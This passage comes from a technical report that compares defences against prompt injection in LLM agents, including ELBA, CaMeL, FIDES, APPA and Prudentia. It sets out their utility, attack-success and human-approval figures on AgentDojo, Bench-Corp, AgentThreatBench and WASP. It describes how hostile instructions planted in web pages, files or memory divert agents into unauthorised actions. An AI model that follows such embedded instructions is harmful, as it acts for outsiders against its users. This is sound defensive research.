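ELBA's developers acknowledge that the policies may rule out legitimate behaviour, but they don't list the tasks that the policies blocked. The blocked tasks were most likely ones in which the agent reads an outsider's web page or message and then has to do something that the outsider couldn't. Costa and colleagues classified nine of the 21 Slack tasks as data dependent. If ELBA's policy blocked the same nine, a model could complete at most 12, and the four models completed 8 to 10. This is only a rough explanation, because the two teams used different policies.

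The developers also ran CaMeL on the same tasks and models. With policies on and no attacks, it completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks, about half as many as ELBA. A likely reason is that CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything. ELBA's lead without attacks is uncertain because there were only 21 tasks. For Opus 4.8, the 95% confidence interval for the lead ran from −7 to +34 points. The lead was clearer under attack, with 105 pairs to compare.

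### Confusing the model and refusing the action

A system that hides untrusted text can lose tasks because the model handles the hidden values badly or because the policy refuses an action. The 2025 tests of FIDES help to separate the two. Costa and colleagues ran three kinds of agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, with policy checks on and off. These are averages over its four simulated applications, without attacks:

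| Agent | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, which reads everything | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Agent that passes hidden values and can never open them | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES, which can question or open hidden values | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With checks on, the plain agent is in effect under a low-water mark policy, because everything it reads affects its label. It lost 42 points on average, but the loss varied greatly by application: its score fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks. On travel tasks it didn't fall (70.0% without checks and 73.0% with them), because the policy let many of the travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted data. An agent under a low-water mark policy loses few completed tasks when few of its actions are protected.

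With its checks turned off, FIDES scored about 24 points below the plain agent. GPT-4o mixed up the names of hidden values, made unnecessary tool calls, and didn't always use the isolated model when it needed to. Turning the checks on lowered its score by about another 11 points. Many of the checks' refusals were intentional. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent has to read a file and do what it says, which is also what an attacker who could edit the file would want.

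A better model reduces the confusion. With the checks off, FIDES running on o1, an early reasoning model, came within 6.3 points of the plain agent. With the checks on, switching to o1 raised its travel score from 41% to 68%.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks in the original 2025 tests of CaMeL and FIDES. In ELBA's newer comparison, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off, and ELBA completed 14 to 18. Current models evidently work well with text they can't see, so CaMeL's much lower scores with its policies on come mainly from refusals. A better model can avoid a refusal only if the policies permit another way to do the task.

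SPA's results support the same conclusion. Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, so that later requests depended on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| What SPA does | Utility across successive requests |
|---|---|
| Shows the planner stored results, no checks | 65.9% |
| Hides stored results from the planner, no checks | 62.5% |
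| Hides stored results and checks integrity and confidentiality | 35.3% |

Hiding the results lowered the score by about 3 points, and the checks lowered it by about 27. The 3-point drop is an average that conceals large changes, since hiding lowered the banking score by 25 points and raised the travel score by 20. On single requests, the checks reduced utility from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the plans passed untrusted tool results to tools that require trusted input.

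SPA writes one plan for each request and never revises a rejected plan, so a second attempt might have avoided some of those failures. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan still retrieved it 89.9% of the time with checks on, compared with 95.4% with them off.

These tests say little about protection. With checks off and stored results hidden, attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, so there was almost nothing for the checks to prevent. (One passage in Girrens and Wang's paper credits the checks with reducing attack success by 25 to 35 points in three applications, but the paper's own tables rule that out.)

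### What the agent can do after a refusal

Whether a refusal stops a task depends partly on whether the agent has another way to finish it. Kravchenko and colleagues tested this with APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. They ran each task ten times per model, half of them with a prompt that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in documents.

| Model | Utility, policy off | Attack success, policy off | Utility, policy on | Attack success, policy on |
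|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.5% | 33.0% | 88.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 35.5% | 89.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.5% | 30.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The policy lowered utility by at most 2.5 points. When APPA refuses a call, it lists recovery plans that might still work, such as getting approval for that exact call or using a cleaned version of the data, and the agent can choose one. Removing the recovery plans but keeping the same policy reduced Luna's utility from 88.0% to 35.0%. Removing child branches instead reduced it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

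One Bench-Corp task shows why child branches matter. A user asks the agent to answer a public forum thread about deployment timeouts, then file an internal ticket asking to raise the timeout to 45 minutes. If the agent reads the thread in its main context, it is no longer allowed to file the ticket, even though the 45-minute figure came from the user. The main agent can still file the ticket if a child branch reads and answers the thread instead.

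Many tasks need both features, so adding the two losses together would count those tasks twice. The sum is 84.5 points, nearly the whole 88-point score. The full version of APPA also ran earlier, not alongside the reduced versions.

Bench-Corp is a favourable test for APPA because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the two together, and each task exercises something APPA can do. The corresponding author has an email address at Archestra, which appears to sell agent software, so independent replication would be valuable.

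APPA reduced task completion more on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks that other people wrote. Undefended agents completed 83% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt, while APPA's agents completed 64% to 77%. The loss for each model and prompt was between 14 and 28 percentage points. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, because on three memory tasks APPA's agents often gave a correct answer without the exact phrase the scorer required. Those tasks account for roughly half of the memory failures. The comparison is also imperfect because the scorer accepted answers from APPA's agents only through a particular tool.

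AgentThreatBench also doesn't measure a drawback of APPA's policy. In the benchmark's email-sorting tasks, APPA completed every run with every model. The policy allowed the agent to label an email only "normal" or "spam", so a stranger couldn't trick it into marking an email important. But the agent also couldn't mark a stranger's honest, urgent email important, and the benchmark didn't penalise that.

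Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two configurations of FIDES that they set up themselves. On Bench-Corp, these completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. They say the FIDES policies didn't include Bench-Corp's rules about exact recipients, the order of steps, actions allowed only once, or outside approval. The results therefore apply only to those two configurations, and a company that wrote fuller policies might do much better.

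A higher completion rate can also come from a gap in the policy. One FIDES configuration completed 87 of 120 runs on AgentThreatBench with DeepSeek and ordinary prompts, while APPA completed 77. The whole difference came from memory tasks, where the FIDES configuration let stored text reach the user unchecked. When prompts encouraged the agents to follow embedded instructions, the same gap let through 103 of 150 memory attacks across the three models.

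### Counting human approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that most studies wrongly compare a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that can take any action, as if a person had approved every one. Without human help, each refused action may cause the defended agent to fail the task. In practice, many commercial agents ask for approval before consequential actions, and the paper counts how many of those requests a rule can avoid.

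Let v(τ) be the number of actions in a run τ that the policy doesn't allow without approval. The paper defines two measures:

- *HITL load* (for "human in the loop") is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k, that is, with no more than k approvals.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent can finish unattended. These are the AgentDojo results with o3-mini, another early reasoning model:

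| Agent | HITL load | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, which asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with integrity labels, which asks only when the policy refuses | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, the rules increase the number of tasks an agent can finish alone. Whether this is the right measure depends on what the company already does. If a staff member at the software company approves every release hold and customer email, labels would save them work, since they would only need to review actions that a stranger's text might have influenced. If the orchestrator currently acts without asking anyone, the company would still complete fewer tasks or have to handle more interruptions.

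Prudentia needs fewer human approvals than FIDES because it plans around the policy. It takes into account which tools require a trusted context, and it must justify opening hidden text before doing so. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with a HITL load of 19.2, while FIDES completed 75.7% with a load of 36.8. Assuming the usual 97 tasks, Prudentia needed about one approval for every four completed tasks, and FIDES needed about one for every two.

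No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every policy violation in a successful run. They also left failed tasks out of the HITL load, although a real user might answer several requests before giving up. The measure counts endorsing a whole email as one interruption, the same as approving one payment.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, which tests agents that operate a web browser. The agents had to comment on or upvote a post on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the pages contained attackers' instructions. These instructions diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and site, and that agent needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia resisted all the attacks and needed no approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent in every setting, and with o3-mini on Reddit it completed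 58.3%, compared with the plain agent's 25.0%.

The rule didn't reduce the number of completed tasks in WASP because the agent never had to read the hidden text, and hiding it removed a distraction. These tasks are close to the best case for this kind of defence, but an orchestrator that has to choose the most serious bug has to rely on what strangers wrote.

### Tokens and running time

Researchers have published relatively little about how these rules affect performance. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because its agents call the model again to write new programs as data arrives. Rewriting programs that the type checker had rejected took only 3.4% of the running time.

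Hiding data can also save tokens. ELBA's developers gave 100 bibliography tasks to ELBA and to an ordinary tool-calling agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent made about four times as many model calls and used 2.5 times as many output tokens and 65 times as many input tokens. It also got 19 of 1,002 citations wrong, while ELBA got none of 925 wrong. ELBA's agent could write a program to sort and copy the records, so it presumably didn't have to read and retype them all. Much of the saving comes from this, so the comparison doesn't measure what an integrity rule would save by itself.

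In FIDES, each question to the isolated model adds a step, which takes time and tokens. Costa and colleagues hadn't optimised this, and their version asked one question at a time. On WASP, Prudentia took between 11% fewer and 13% more turns than the plain agent, but turns can differ greatly in length. Kravchenko and colleagues give no token or running-time figures for APPA.

### What the benchmarks leave out

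AgentDojo's tasks are short. In a typical one, the agent reads something, acts on it and stops, so it doesn't matter whether it still has its authority afterwards. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much the low-water mark would reduce task completion for an orchestrator that works all day.

AgentDojo also counts some lucky results as successes. Only 19% of its Slack tasks can be done without any model reading untrusted text, yet the agent in Costa and colleagues' tests that never opened hidden values scored 38%. It sometimes guessed correctly, passed an incomplete check, or stopped when that happened to be the right answer.

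The 95% interval for Opus 4.7's completion rate under ELBA's policy, 46.1% to 49.3%, is narrow because the same 21 tasks were run repeatedly. It doesn't account for how the rate would vary with other tasks. Each task makes up nearly five points of the rate, so a company with different tasks could see a very different result.

APPA recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. If the runs were independent, that would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%. But the runs reuse 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

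Ranking systems by scores from different benchmarks would be a mistake. Versions of FIDES scored 48% on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 36% to 46% on Bench-Corp and 24% to 74% on AgentThreatBench. We can't tell whether APPA or ELBA would suit the software company better by comparing APPA's 88% on Bench-Corp with ELBA's 48% on Slack tasks.

### Sorting tasks by what they need from a report

A company can learn more by looking at its own tasks and asking what the orchestrator needs from each report.

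| What the orchestrator needs | Example from the software company | What lets it keep its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | announce Thursday's maintenance while a subagent tidies the tracker | any of the rules, if it leaves the report unread or acts first |
| To pass on content unread | file the subagent's summary as a ticket for the security team | labels on single values |
| A few bounded facts | assign entry 317 to the login team | endorsement of a fixed form or of single values |
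| Open-ended judgment | decide whether a new kind of flaw justifies a hold | human approval, or checks on actions whose damage the company can accept |

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks in a similar way. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that an agent can do by passing data along without any model reading it, and 51 that need an isolated model to summarise or extract something. The other 20 are data-dependent. So in principle, about four in five tasks don't require the main agent to read untrusted text.

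The strict policy suits tasks where the orchestrator doesn't need to read the subagent's report. The low-water mark also works, as long as the orchestrator takes its protected actions before reading the report or has a child branch read it. If such a task fails, the cause is usually an unnecessary read or steps in the wrong order, and better planning can fix it.

When an orchestrator has to pass on a subagent's report but doesn't need to read it, labels on single values work well, provided that the destination accepts Low text. The plain low-water mark doesn't work well, because an agent without hidden values has to read the report to copy it, and after reading the report it can't send it. The strict policy allows the transfer only if the report goes directly from the subagent to a Low destination. How many of these tasks still fail depends mostly on how well the model handles hidden values,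 and newer models are better at it.

Some tasks depend on only a few bounded facts. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar entry if there is one. The isolated model first answers yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The policy therefore has to allow a stranger to influence one bit of the decision.

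Neither the strict policy nor the plain low-water mark allows this, so the company has to add endorsement and be willing to accept the worst answer the form permits. The published FIDES scores don't show how many tasks endorsement would recover, because Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers out of the version they tested. They found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

**Open-ended judgment.** When the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the agent can't know which facts it needs until it reads the file. A form that allowed for every possible instruction would provide no protection. These tasks account for most of the unavoidable loss. The company can have a person approve the action or endorse the file. Letting the agent choose between the two reduced the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load by up to a factor of 2.5 on AgentDojo's data-dependent tasks. For actions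 that are easy to reverse, the company can let the orchestrator read everything but limit what it may do.

A company can use this sorting to estimate its own losses. Suppose the orchestrator gets 100 requests a week, each of which ends in a protected action. In 40 it needs nothing from the report, in 30 it only has to pass content on, in 20 it needs a few bounded facts, and in 10 it has to exercise open-ended judgment. If the model makes no mistakes and nobody gives approvals, the results would be:

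| Rule | Requests completed | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark, with protected actions first | 40 | 60 |
| Labels on single values | 70 | 30 |
| Labels on single values, with endorsement of fixed forms | 90 | 10 |

With approvals, a person would have to handle 60, 30 or 10 requests a week. The mix of requests is invented, and a real model would make mistakes at every step. Still, the calculation suggests that a company whose requests mostly need content passed along should put its effort into value labels, while one whose requests mostly need judgment would gain little from them and should plan for more approvals.

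Some requests can also be split. In the staff member's original request, a subagent can make the open-ended judgment about which bug is most serious and return an entry number and a team. Assigning the bug then requires only bounded facts. A person would have to decide only about holds that the company's own login test can't settle.
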